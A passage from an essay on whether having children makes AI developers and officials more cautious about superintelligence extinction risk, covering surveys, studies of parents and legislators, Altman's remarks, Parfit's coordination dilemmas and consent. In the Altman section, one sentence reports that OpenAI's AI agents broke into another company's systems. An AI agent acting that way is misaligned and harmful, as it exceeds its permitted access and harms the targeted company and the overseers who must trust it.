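Mutual care can also inflate the totals. Suppose a father and his son each add half of the other's *total* utility to their own. The father's total then includes half of the son's, which includes half of the father's, and so on. This loop multiplies both totals by 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33. The son still counts for half as much as the father, so the father's decision doesn't change, but his total is a third too high as a measure of how well his life is going. If each gave the other's total full weight, the sum would have no finite value.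 It is safer to apply the care weight only to the years of the other person's own life.

### Does love run equally in both directions?

Barro and Becker avoid the loop by assuming that parents care about their children but not the reverse. Real children do care about their parents, and how much they care affects whether concern for younger and older relatives roughly cancels out, as Bostrom suggests.

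Albertini, Kohli and Vogel (2007) found in *Intergenerational Transfers of Time and Money in European Families* that older Europeans gave their children more money and practical help than they received from them. This is weak evidence about love, because parents in their sixties often have savings and a paid-off house while their children struggle to pay rent. The children may give less because their parents need less.

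The surveys that asked about another adult in the household come closer to measuring care. According to the review for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Hammitt and Haninger's respondents would pay about 1.2 times as much to protect the other adult as to protect themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. They would pay 1.8 times as much to protect a child. In a later survey about illnesses such as influenza, migraine and cancer, respondents would pay 2.5 times as much for another adult and 3 times as much for a child. So part of the apparent premium on children may be a willingness to put any family member ahead of oneself.

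The other adult was probably a partner more often than an elderly parent. But if a fifty-year-old with 30 years left valued his mother's life at 1.2 times his own when she had only ten years left, his care weight for each of her years would be 3.6. At about that weight, her wish for an immediate launch would cancel his family's reason to wait. It is equally possible that people care less about a death that costs only ten years. A survey about elderly parents could help settle this.

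*Mortality in Parents after Death of a Child in Denmark* (Jiong Li and colleagues, 2003) compared about 21,000 parents who had lost a child with a much larger group who had not. Bereaved mothers had a death rate 43% higher than other mothers over up to 18 years. In the first three years, their rate of death from unnatural causes, such as accidents and suicide, was nearly four times as high. Bereaved fathers had only an early rise of about 57% in unnatural deaths.

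In the other direction, *Mortality after Parental Death in Childhood* (Li et al., 2014) found that people in Denmark, Sweden and Finland who lost a parent before turning 18 had a death rate about 50% higher than others. The two effects are similar in size, but that doesn't show that parents and children love each other equally. A child who loses a parent may also lose income and daily care, and may have inherited the condition that killed the parent. Neither study shows how a fifty-year-old is affected when his eighty-year-old mother dies. He has probably expected her death for years, and may cope well with it however much he loved her.

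Grief also makes it harder to apply survey payments to extinction. The survey questions describe a reduction in one person's risk while everyone else's stays the same, so a mother who imagines her son's death also imagines living on without him. When she imagines her own death, she may think of him growing up without her. This could be one reason younger parents will pay more than non-parents to reduce risks to their own health, as reported in *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions*.

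If a catastrophe killed a mother and her son together, she wouldn't grieve for him and he wouldn't grow up without her. None of the main surveys covered a danger like that. Her care weight in extinction should be lower than the surveys suggest if much of what she would pay for her son's safety is to avoid her own grief, and higher if much of what she would pay for her own safety is for his sake.

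## Does having children make powerful people more cautious?

Parents say they would pay a lot to make a child slightly safer, but someone can be careful about a child's food and car seat and still be careless about dangers that threaten everyone. If having children made people more cautious about those dangers too, it would be reassuring if the people deciding when to launch a superintelligence were parents. The most useful evidence comes from studies of climate change, which will also do much of its harm within the lifetimes of today's children, and from studies of politicians, who make decisions for millions of other people.

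### New parents and the climate

Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, tested what they call the *legacy hypothesis*, that having a child makes people think about the world they will leave behind and so take better care of the environment.

Simply comparing parents with other people is a poor test of this, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. In the British survey that Thomas and colleagues used, people who had a baby during the study were 29 years old on average, compared with 48 for everyone else. The new parents also had higher incomes. Any difference in attitudes could therefore be due to the baby, their age or their income.

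Thomas and colleagues therefore looked at how the same people changed over time. They surveyed 18,176 people in 2009 or 2010 and again about three years later, and 1,656 of them had a child in between. Three of the questions were about attitudes to green living, and another eleven were about how often people did things like switching off unused lights or taking fewer flights. If the legacy hypothesis is right, the new parents should have become greener than people of similar age and income who didn't have a baby.

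People who had a new child were no different on most questions, but they became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to use public transport instead of driving, and to share car journeys. Each of these three habits fell by between 0.11 and 0.15 points, relative to other people, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". First-time parents also became slightly less likely to switch off lights. The only encouraging result was that first-time parents who had already cared more than most about the environment became a little keener to do more for it, but their reported habits didn't improve.

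Thomas and colleagues suggest that new parents put their child's immediate comfort and health first and have less time for anything else. A father who turns up the heating at three in the morning does it out of love, but the same love may leave him with less attention for what will happen to the child in thirty years.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, followed 23,027 people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2015, a sample that included 1,522 births. They questioned many participants several times so they could look for sudden changes, gradual changes, and changes that began before the birth. Their six measures included belief that climate change is real and willingness to accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. None changed significantly after a birth, and mothers and fathers didn't clearly differ.

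The New Zealand estimates are fairly precise. On every measure, the average change was unlikely to be larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is the typical spread in people's answers. But only around 400 of the births were first children, and a third child probably changes a parent's outlook less than a first. When Milfont and colleagues looked at first births separately, belief that climate change is real seemed to rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of effects tested.

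Both studies cover only the first few years after a birth, and parents may think more about the distant future when they are less tired. More importantly, nearly all the questions were about what people believe or what they do at home. One family's decision to drive to work makes no noticeable difference to the climate, so a mother can give up the bus without putting her baby in more danger, but the head of an AI company may have a real influence on whether their own children live. These studies are evidence against the idea that having a baby automatically makes people plan for the long term, but they can't show how a parent would act if the child's survival depended on the decision.

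Thomas and colleagues also describe two experiments in which thinking about children or the future had more effect than having children. In one, people who had just written about how they wanted future generations to remember them gave more to an environmental organisation. In the other, people judged the risk from asbestos more harshly when the researcher asked them to imagine being a parent, but having children at home seemed to make no difference. A developer with children may therefore behave no differently from one without, except when something reminds them of their children.

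### When the child is watching

Fornwagner and Hauser (2021), in *Climate Action for (My) Children*, tested a very direct reminder. They recruited 368 parents in public places in Innsbruck, Austria, each with a child aged 7 to 14. Every parent received €69, which they could keep or spend on up to 46 real trees, at €1.50 each, that would grow on two mountains near the city. The researchers randomly assigned parents to decide alone or in front of an adult stranger, a child they didn't know, or their own child.

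Parents bought 37.1 trees on average when nobody was watching, and the same number in front of an adult stranger. They bought 38.2 in front of an unknown child and 39.6 in front of their own. The average was therefore about two and a half trees higher with their own child there than with nobody watching, a difference worth less than €4. With only 92 parents in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. When Fornwagner and Hauser adjusted for education, employment and other characteristics, the gap grew to 3.7 trees but was still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

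The experiment may understate the effect of being reminded of one's child. Two-thirds of the parents spent all their money on trees, so they couldn't have given more, whoever was watching. The parents who decided alone had left their child at a supervised play area just outside the booth, so they had hardly forgotten the child. On the other hand, a parent might buy more trees in front of a child to set a good example or avoid looking mean, without thinking about the child's future. Since everyone in the experiment was a parent, it can't show whether parents are more generous than other people. Fornwagner and Hauser cite earlier research in which parents were not more generous.

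Fornwagner and Hauser also divided the parents by their views on climate change. They report that the presence of a parent's own child made a difference only to those who were convinced that it is happening, that humans are the main cause and that most scientists agree. We would expect this, because people have no reason to protect a child from a danger they don't believe in. But in the adjusted estimates of how many trees people would have bought without the limit of 46, the child's presence added about 18 trees among the convinced and 13 among the sceptical. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but both are so uncertain that the difference between them means very little.

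Whether having children makes a developer more cautious depends partly on how likely the developer thinks extinction is. Concern for their children makes extinction seem worse but no more likely, so a developer who puts the risk at one in a million can love their children as much as any parent does and still see no reason to stop work.

Children can, however, change what their parents believe. Lawson et al. (2019) tested a climate course for middle-school pupils in North Carolina. Parents whose children took the course expressed more concern about climate change than parents whose children didn't. The effect was strongest among fathers and conservative parents, who had been the least concerned beforehand, and daughters seemed especially persuasive. This suggests that a twelve-year-old who has learned about a danger at school may influence a parent more than a newborn can. A developer's daughter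 could at least raise the subject by asking her father whether his work could kill everyone.

### What parents think about AI

In the United States, parents of children under 18 are more enthusiastic about AI than other adults, the opposite of what we would expect if parenthood made people wary of it. YouGov compared the two groups in two online surveys in the spring of 2026, each of about 1,100 adult citizens.

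| Response to AI | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Excited about advances in AI | 28% | 13% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on their own life | 44% | 27% |
| Have a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 12% | 4% |

Having children may not be the reason for these differences. Most parents of young children are of working age, while the other group includes nearly all retired people, many of whom have grown-up children. Younger adults may be more comfortable with new technology. Parents may also like AI because it is useful to them, since a third had used it to help with homework. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers (24% to 12%) to think that AI will do parenting more good than harm, so speaking of a single parental attitude may be misleading.

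Some of parents' most common worries about AI are about money. In an October 2025 survey of American parents by YouGov and Capita, an organisation concerned with families, 44% expected AI to make their family less financially secure in the long run, and 19% expected it to make them more secure.

Another survey by YouGov asked American adults in general about the dangers of technology. It found that 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 79% were concerned about the effects of technology on children's development. Extinction would kill children too, but people may reasonably worry about it less if they think it is very unlikely and that harm to children's development is already happening. Still, the gap suggests that concern for children usually focuses on familiar, everyday harms.

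Even people who think extinction is likely seldom treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, ranked other issues higher. Many of these people must have children. Perhaps they didn't really mean what they told the pollster, or perhaps they thought voters could do nothing about the risk, an explanation that would not apply to someone running an AI laboratory.

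### Legislators with daughters

Politicians have more influence than ordinary voters, so their behaviour is better evidence of how parenthood affects powerful people. But most politicians are parents, which leaves no good comparison group. In *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023) studied the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives who had biological children. Their sample included at least 361 of the 435 members in each Congress, so if parenthood makes legislators cautious, it already affects more than four-fifths of the House. The few members without children probably differ from the rest in age, religion or the kind of district they represent, so we couldn't attribute a difference in their votes to parenthood.

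Researchers get round this problem by comparing parents with each other. People choose whether to have children, but they don't usually choose a child's sex. Among congressmen with two children, whether one has two daughters or two sons is almost entirely luck. If the fathers of daughters vote differently on average, the daughters are probably the reason. Economists call this a *natural experiment*, because chance has assigned people to groups much as a researcher would.

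Comparing parents by how many daughters they have works only between parents with the same number of children. If some couples keep having children until they have a girl, the number of daughters depends partly on family size, which may be connected with the parents' religion and politics. Researchers often leave out adopted children and stepchildren too, because people may consider a child's sex when they decide to adopt or remarry.

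Washington (2008) used this method in *Female Socialization* and found that each extra daughter made members of Congress more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* gives some of the figures, using the National Organization for Women's scores out of 100. Among members with two children, those with one daughter scored nine points higher on average than those with two sons, and those with two daughters scored another 18 points higher. This seemed to be strong evidence that children change how powerful people behave.

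But the result didn't hold in other periods. In *Family Ties?*, Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) studied more recent Congresses, from 2007 to 2017, and found little sign of an effect. They suggested that legislators had less freedom to follow their personal feelings as the parties moved further apart. Green and colleagues tested this explanation by extending the data back to 1981, when the parties were closer together. If polarisation had weakened the influence of daughters, that influence should have been strongest in those early years.

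Across all 20 Congresses that Green and colleagues studied, each extra daughter raised a member's score on women's issues by an average of 0.019, an effect so small that it could easily be due to chance. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on the same scale was 0.649, about 34 times as large. In the four Congresses that Washington had studied, the effect was 0.056, about a twelfth of the gap between the parties.

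Green and colleagues repeated Washington's analysis and found nothing wrong with it, but she happened to study an unusual group. Members who served during the four Congresses she studied showed an effect of daughters throughout their careers, but other members didn't. Green and colleagues also point out that researchers could look for effects like this in many countries, periods and institutions. People notice the striking results and forget the rest, so we should expect some of the best-known results to fail when tested on new data.

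Politicians may care about their daughters even if the average effect of having one is near zero, because some fathers may move left and others right. Two fathers who love their daughters equally may disagree about whether easier access to abortion would be good for them. Green and colleagues mention research in which having daughters made people's views more conservative, apparently because parents of girls disapproved more of teenage sex. Nobody disagrees that extinction would be bad for a daughter, so if a father believed the danger was real, his love could only make him more cautious, unless he also thought that delay would endanger her.

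We can't learn much about extinction from this method, because a catastrophe would kill sons as well as daughters, so a father of two girls has no more reason to fear it than a father of two boys. We would need a case in which chance decides whether people have children at all. We could compare people whose fertility treatment succeeded with people whose treatment failed, since both groups wanted a child. But it would be hard to find enough legislators or heads of laboratories who had been through it.

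### What Sam Altman says about fatherhood

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, became a father in February 2025. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) reports a Bloomberg interview from that June in which he said that having a son had "totally rewired all of my priorities" and that he had noticed the change within the first hour. Asked whether it had affected his view of building advanced AI, he replied that a lot of people had told him they were glad he was having a child, because they thought he would "make better decisions for humanity as a whole". He added that he "really wanted to get it right before" and still did.

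The people who congratulated Altman assumed that fatherhood would make him more careful with everyone else's future. He politely declined to agree. He said he already wanted to get it right, so his son's birth gave him no new motive. This is hard to reconcile with his description of a complete rewiring of his priorities, unless he meant his private life, as new parents often do.

Sam Altman returned to the subject in 2026 on the podcast *Mostly Human*, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...*. He said people often asked whether, as a father, he felt more responsible for not destroying the world. He answered, "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI", and added that nothing else would matter if that happened. The highest-order bit is the digit that counts most in a binary number, so he meant that this was his first priority.

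Taken literally, the remark means that he would refuse any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit, and so would never launch a system with even a tiny chance of killing everyone. He presumably meant something weaker. He may think that the risk is small, that OpenAI can reduce it, or that other companies would go ahead without him. We can learn his first priority from the remark, but we can't tell whether fatherhood changed it.

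He did say that his feelings about small children using iPads and algorithmic feeds had "changed hugely". He had watched children slightly older than his son refuse to give up a tablet. This fits the surveys and the studies of new parents fairly well, since he is worried about an everyday harm he can see. But he also thinks about the distant future. He used to write letters every night for his children to read when they were older, until his lawyers told him to stop.

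Altman also said he loves that his son will "grow up in a world where computers are smarter than him". A parent who sees advanced AI as a gift to their child may be in more of a hurry because of the child. Yet Altman doesn't intend to let his son use AI for a while, and wants him to "play in the dirt for now". It would be unfair to treat a remark about toys as a view about when to launch a superintelligence. Still, patience is the right attitude to a healthy small child's interests, because the child loses very little by waiting.

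We should be careful about drawing conclusions from these statements. Altman leads a company that needs customers, investors and governments to trust it, and a new father who puts humanity's survival first is easier to trust. He may be sincere, but he would have good reason to say these things whether or not they were true, and even an honest person can be wrong about how much a baby has changed them.

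Altman's conduct is better evidence than his words, but it is also hard to interpret. In the interview in which he described fatherhood, he also promoted Stargate, OpenAI's enormous data-centre project. He might have moved even faster without a son, so a critic can't conclude from this that fatherhood didn't slow him down. We also can't simply compare OpenAI before and after his son's birth in February 2025, because its technology, income and competitors changed at the same time. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but that was after its own AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A chief executive without children might well have ordered the same pause.

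Parenthood could also make a developer *less* willing to recognise a danger. Most parents would find it unbearable to think that their work might kill their child, and deciding that the risk was exaggerated would be less painful than changing the work. Someone without children has less need of that comfort. This is speculation, but it would explain how a devoted parent could work on something that other people think is likely to kill everyone.

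A study that followed AI researchers over several years, as Thomas and colleagues followed the British public, could test these possibilities. It would record when people had children and ask them each year how likely they thought extinction was and how high a risk they would accept. It would need both questions because a new mother might lower the risk she would accept from 10% to 2% and, in the same year, lower her estimate of the actual risk from 5% to 1%. She would sincerely believe that her child had made her more cautious, but she would continue the same work because her estimate was still below the risk she would accept.

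## May developers and officials give their own children extra weight when the risk falls on everyone?

A pilot whose daughter is on board has an extra reason to land safely, and every other passenger benefits. But if the daughter falls ill in mid-air and the pilot decides to land in a dangerous storm to get her to hospital, the other passengers may object to being put at risk for her sake.

One could predict that AI developers and public officials are safer to trust with other people's lives if they have children. That is easy to confuse with the claim that they are allowed to count their own children for more than other people's when they decide what risk everyone should run. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that nobody who decides for everyone is entitled to favour their own family.

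### Sharing the danger

The case for trusting parents is that nobody can protect their own child from extinction without protecting everyone else's. A factory owner who poisons a river can move his family upstream, but no family can escape a catastrophe that kills everyone. A developer who refuses a 10% risk of extinction purely for her son's sake also spares two billion other children that risk.

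This works only as long as what is good for her son is also good for other children, and the benefits of superintelligence may reach some children and not others. A reader of Bostrom's paper asked why his calculations assume that everyone would get a longer life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful launch gives the developer's son 1,400 years, but only one in ten other children gets the treatment and the rest live 75 years, as they would have without a launch. If the alternative is never launching, the son gains on average at any extinction risk below about 95%. Other children would live about 208 years on average after a successful launch, so they gain only if the risk is below about 64%. A developer who thought only of her son could accept an 80% risk that was terrible for nearly everyone else's children.

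Even if everyone gets the treatment, a healthy young child's interests don't represent those of the whole public. A five-year-old can safely wait decades for a safer launch, but a woman of eighty can't. A trustee who gave great weight to her own five-year-old would let many old people die waiting. A developer whose child is dying, by contrast, has a reason to hurry that most other parents don't share.

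### Leaders without children

If having children makes leaders more trustworthy, leaders without children might seem less trustworthy. Andrea Leadsom suggested something like this in July 2016, when she and Theresa May were competing to lead Britain's Conservative Party and become prime minister. Leadsom told *The Times* that being a mother gave her "a very real stake" in the country's future. She said that May, who had no children, might have nieces and nephews, but that Leadsom's own children would be directly part of what happened next. After an outcry, Leadsom apologised to May and withdrew from the contest within days.

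JD Vance made a harsher version of the claim in a 2021 television interview while running for the US Senate. He complained that people without "a direct stake" in the country were running it. He named Kamala Harris, who has two stepchildren, and Pete Buttigieg, who was trying to adopt and became a father soon afterwards.

If leaders are self-interested, there is some reason to think that parents have a greater stake in the future. A childless leader of sixty who cares only about her own life has no reason to worry about 2080, whereas a leader who counts her daughter's life as part of her own good does. But a politician who cared about the future only for her family's sake would be alarming whether or not she had children. Most people without children care about somebody who will outlive them, and many care about strangers. A childless leader also has a direct stake in preventing extinction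 during her lifetime, since it would kill her too.

Concern for one's own children can also conflict with the interests of other people's children. A king who starts a war to secure his son's inheritance is thinking about the next generation, but his subjects' sons have to fight it. The studies of new parents in Britain and New Zealand give little reason to expect that having a child makes people more concerned about long-term dangers in general. Voters would learn more from what a candidate has done about such dangers than from whether she has children.

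### When every parent puts their own child first

Suppose developers and officials do give their own children extra weight. Parfit argues that this can be bad for the children themselves. He imagines two parents who can't communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one.

To illustrate his case with invented numbers, suppose your child and mine are each about to catch two illnesses, one requiring two weeks in hospital and the other three. Each of us can prevent either the shorter illness in our own child or the longer one in the other's child. The table shows how long the children spend in hospital.

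| | You help your own child | You help my child |
|---|---|---|
| I help my own child | Mine 3 weeks, yours 3 weeks | Mine 0 weeks, yours 5 weeks |
| I help your child | Mine 5 weeks, yours 0 weeks | Mine 2 weeks, yours 2 weeks |

Whatever you do, my child spends two fewer weeks in hospital if I help my own, and the same is true for you. But if we both put our own child first, both children spend three weeks in hospital when they could have spent two.

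Parfit thinks two-person cases like this are rare but larger ones are common. His example is a community of poor fishermen with declining fish stocks. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching as much as he can, but if they all do so, all their children go hungry.

How serious a problem this is depends on whether concern for one's children is self-interest or morality. Under the Self-interest Theory, each person should do what is best for themselves given what others do, and both parents in the example succeed at that if their children's good is part of their own. Parfit therefore doesn't think such cases refute the theory. But he thinks morality is meant to guide how we *all* act. If every parent follows a moral duty to put their own children first, and all the children suffer as a result, something is wrong with the duty as stated.

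His remedy is that in such cases we should all ideally stop giving priority to our own children. Since some people won't cooperate, he adds that each parent ought to do so if they believe enough parents will cooperate for those parents' children to do better than if nobody did. For example, a fisherman should limit his catch if enough others do, even though his own children would eat slightly better if he caught more.

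Parfit makes an exception for parental love. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of six. He thinks that parents who love their children may find it impossible to do anything else, and that we should accept this as a drawback of their love. He is stricter with governments, which he thinks ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when doing so would be better for all their citizens.

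### Two developers who each trust themselves

A race between AI developers can have the same structure. Suppose Anna and Ben run rival laboratories, and each has a young child. Whoever finishes first will launch a superintelligence. Anna believes that her system would have a 4% chance of killing everyone if she took care, and that Ben's would have a 16% chance if he did. Hurrying doubles the risk from either laboratory. If they work at the same speed, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, that one finishes first. The table shows Anna's estimate of the risk to her child.

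| | Ben takes care | Ben hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Anna takes care | 10% | 32% |
| Anna hurries | 8% | 20% |

Anna thinks her child is safer if she hurries, whatever Ben does, and Ben thinks the same about his own child and Anna's choice. So both hurry, and each now puts the risk to their own child at 20%, when it would have been 10% if both had taken care.

This resembles the history of the real companies as the mathematician Olle Häggström describes it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and then xAI. Häggström thinks these companies press ahead partly because people in each believe it is important for humanity that their company reaches superintelligence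 first.

Anna and Ben can't both be right that the other is four times as dangerous. If the two laboratories are in fact equally dangerous, hurrying alone doubles the risk to both children. Anna's reason to hurry also depends on how strong the distrust is. If each thought the other only twice as dangerous, Anna would put the risk at 6% if both took care and 8% if she alone hurried, so she would have no reason to hurry unless she expected Ben to.

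The two parents in Parfit's case would escape their dilemma if they cared equally about both children, but equal concern would not stop Anna and Ben from racing. A catastrophe would kill both their children, so someone who cared equally about every child in the world but shared Anna's low opinion of Ben would hurry just as she does. They race because they distrust each other, and love for their own children only makes them feel that distrust more strongly. Partiality would give them a separate motive to race if the winner's family could expect to get the treatment first.

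Small risks can also add up across companies, even when the companies trust each other. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development over a 2% risk of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. A parent could honestly judge each release acceptable for their own child and still help create a total risk they would not have accepted.

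### "If I stop, nothing changes"

A developer who admits all this may still say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because others would carry on. But even a small chance of making a difference can matter when many lives are at stake. In Parfit's example, a nuclear engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people.

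Suppose an engineer's resignation has one chance in a million of preventing extinction. With eight billion people alive, resigning would save 8,000 lives on average. Häggström makes the same calculation about releasing a new model, though he is wary of relying on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles. For the engineer's own ten-year-old, with seventy years left to live, the resignation adds about 37 minutes of life on average. So the engineer can fairly say that resigning would achieve almost nothing only if they count just their own family. Parfit makes a similar point about voting, which is much easier to justify by the expected benefit to everyone than by what the voter stands to gain.

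If two laboratories are about to launch equally deadly systems on the same day, neither can save anyone by stopping alone. Parfit says that people in this position may still act wrongly, because they *together* cause the harm. He holds responsible the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He adds that the harm would also have been prevented if the culprits and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but this doesn't make Fred Astaire one of the culprits. Both laboratories therefore belong to the responsible group, while a small company ten years behind them does not.

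The defence is stronger if stopping alone would make things worse. By Anna's estimates, taking care while Ben hurries raises the risk to her child from 20% to 32%. Parfit's threshold doesn't require her to take care alone, because it applies only if she believes that enough others will cooperate, and here that means Ben.

But Anna and Ben can talk to each other, and Parfit points out that when parents can communicate, ordinary morality requires them to make a joint conditional promise. Each agrees not to put their own child first if the other agrees too, because making that promise is the best thing each can do for their own child. Anna and Ben wouldn't have to agree on which of them is more dangerous, because each thinks the risk is lower if both take care. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the promise, which may be difficult. Still, a developer who says "I can't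 stop alone" has a reason to offer to stop together, and we should doubt their sincerity if they have never made that offer.

### What officials owe to other people's children

Parents mostly favour their children with their own time and money. A health minister may pay for her daughter to have a private operation, but she may not move her daughter up the public waiting list. Voters gave her control of the list so that she would use it for everyone, and a patient pushed down the list could reasonably complain.

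Although the head of an AI company isn't a public official, deciding whether to risk everyone's life is more like controlling the waiting list than spending a salary. It would be strange if someone who took this power without asking anybody were freer to favour their own family than someone who received it from voters.

American law already treats an official's family as a possible source of bias. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code, bars executive branch officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract or an application, in which they know they have a financial interest. A spouse's or minor child's financial interest counts as the official's own. If an official's ten-year-old owns shares in an AI company, the official generally can't help decide whether that company gets a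 government contract. There are exceptions for interests too small or remote to matter, and the person who appointed the official can grant a waiver in advance.

Although this rule treats the child's gain as if it were the parent's, it probably doesn't support wide self-interest. Its purpose seems to be to keep officials' judgement honest, and a rule with that purpose can't show what makes a parent's life go well. The United States Code allows a waiver unless the interest is substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The rule also covers the financial interests of an official's business partner, and of any company with which the official is negotiating for a job, yet nobody would conclude that a future employer's profits are part of the official's well-being. And it leaves out grown-up children, though parents don't stop caring about them at eighteen.

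The law does count against the idea that a personal stake in a decision always makes someone a better trustee, since it treats a stake as a reason to step aside. However, section 208 is about financial interests, and a child's survival isn't one. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the section requires officials to step aside only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on those interests. If a child's survival disqualified people from decisions about extinction, every parent in government would have to step aside, and the same reasoning would disqualify everyone who wanted to stay alive.

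The shares are a problem because most other families don't own them. A healthy child's interest in avoiding extinction is much like other children's, so it gives the public little reason to worry. An official whose daughter will die within a year without a new treatment is in a different position. Section 208 doesn't cover her daughter's illness, because no money is at stake, but the reasoning behind the rule suggests that someone else should decide when to launch.

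### Asking the other parents

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. If the driver's own daughter were in the front seat, the passengers might more readily believe that he thought the jump was safe, but he would still have to ask them.

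It is unclear how to ask eight billion people for their consent. A patient can refuse a treatment, but if each person on Earth could veto a technology that affected everyone, nobody could ever introduce one, as Häggström acknowledges. He therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Young children can't vote, although they have the most years to lose. Their parents could vote with them in mind, or cast an extra vote for each child, but a parent who voted to accept the risk would be accepting it for other people's children too.

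Consent is also central to Häggström's criticism of Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk for the sake of people now alive. He objects that Bostrom never mentions it, and says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also objects that the calculation counts people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want. Häggström's own concern for future generations, for example, isn't included. He suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible.

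In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered a similar complaint about future generations by saying that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to people living in other countries. Another reader replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom thought they spend far less on such things than on the present population. He is probably right about the spending, but people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any.

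The strongest answer to Häggström is that waiting isn't safe either. Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title, saying that if *nobody* builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The taxi passengers lose only five minutes by refusing the jump, but about 62 million people die each year of delay, and none of them agreed to wait. On this view, Häggström is wrong to require permission for a launch but not for a delay.

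This is a good reason to reject the taxi as a complete analogy, but it doesn't remove the need to ask for consent. Bostrom compares a launch to surgery, and surgeons ask even dying patients before they operate. A commenter on the paper similarly objected that Bostrom leaves the decision about surgery to a social planner, without considering the patient's preferences. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation on their own dying daughter, but not on the healthy boy in the next bed, even if a single operation would have to be performed on both children. If the majority voted to wait, the girl's parents could reply that they hadn't consented to her death. Häggström's proposal would give them a vote, but it wouldn't let them overrule the boy's parents.
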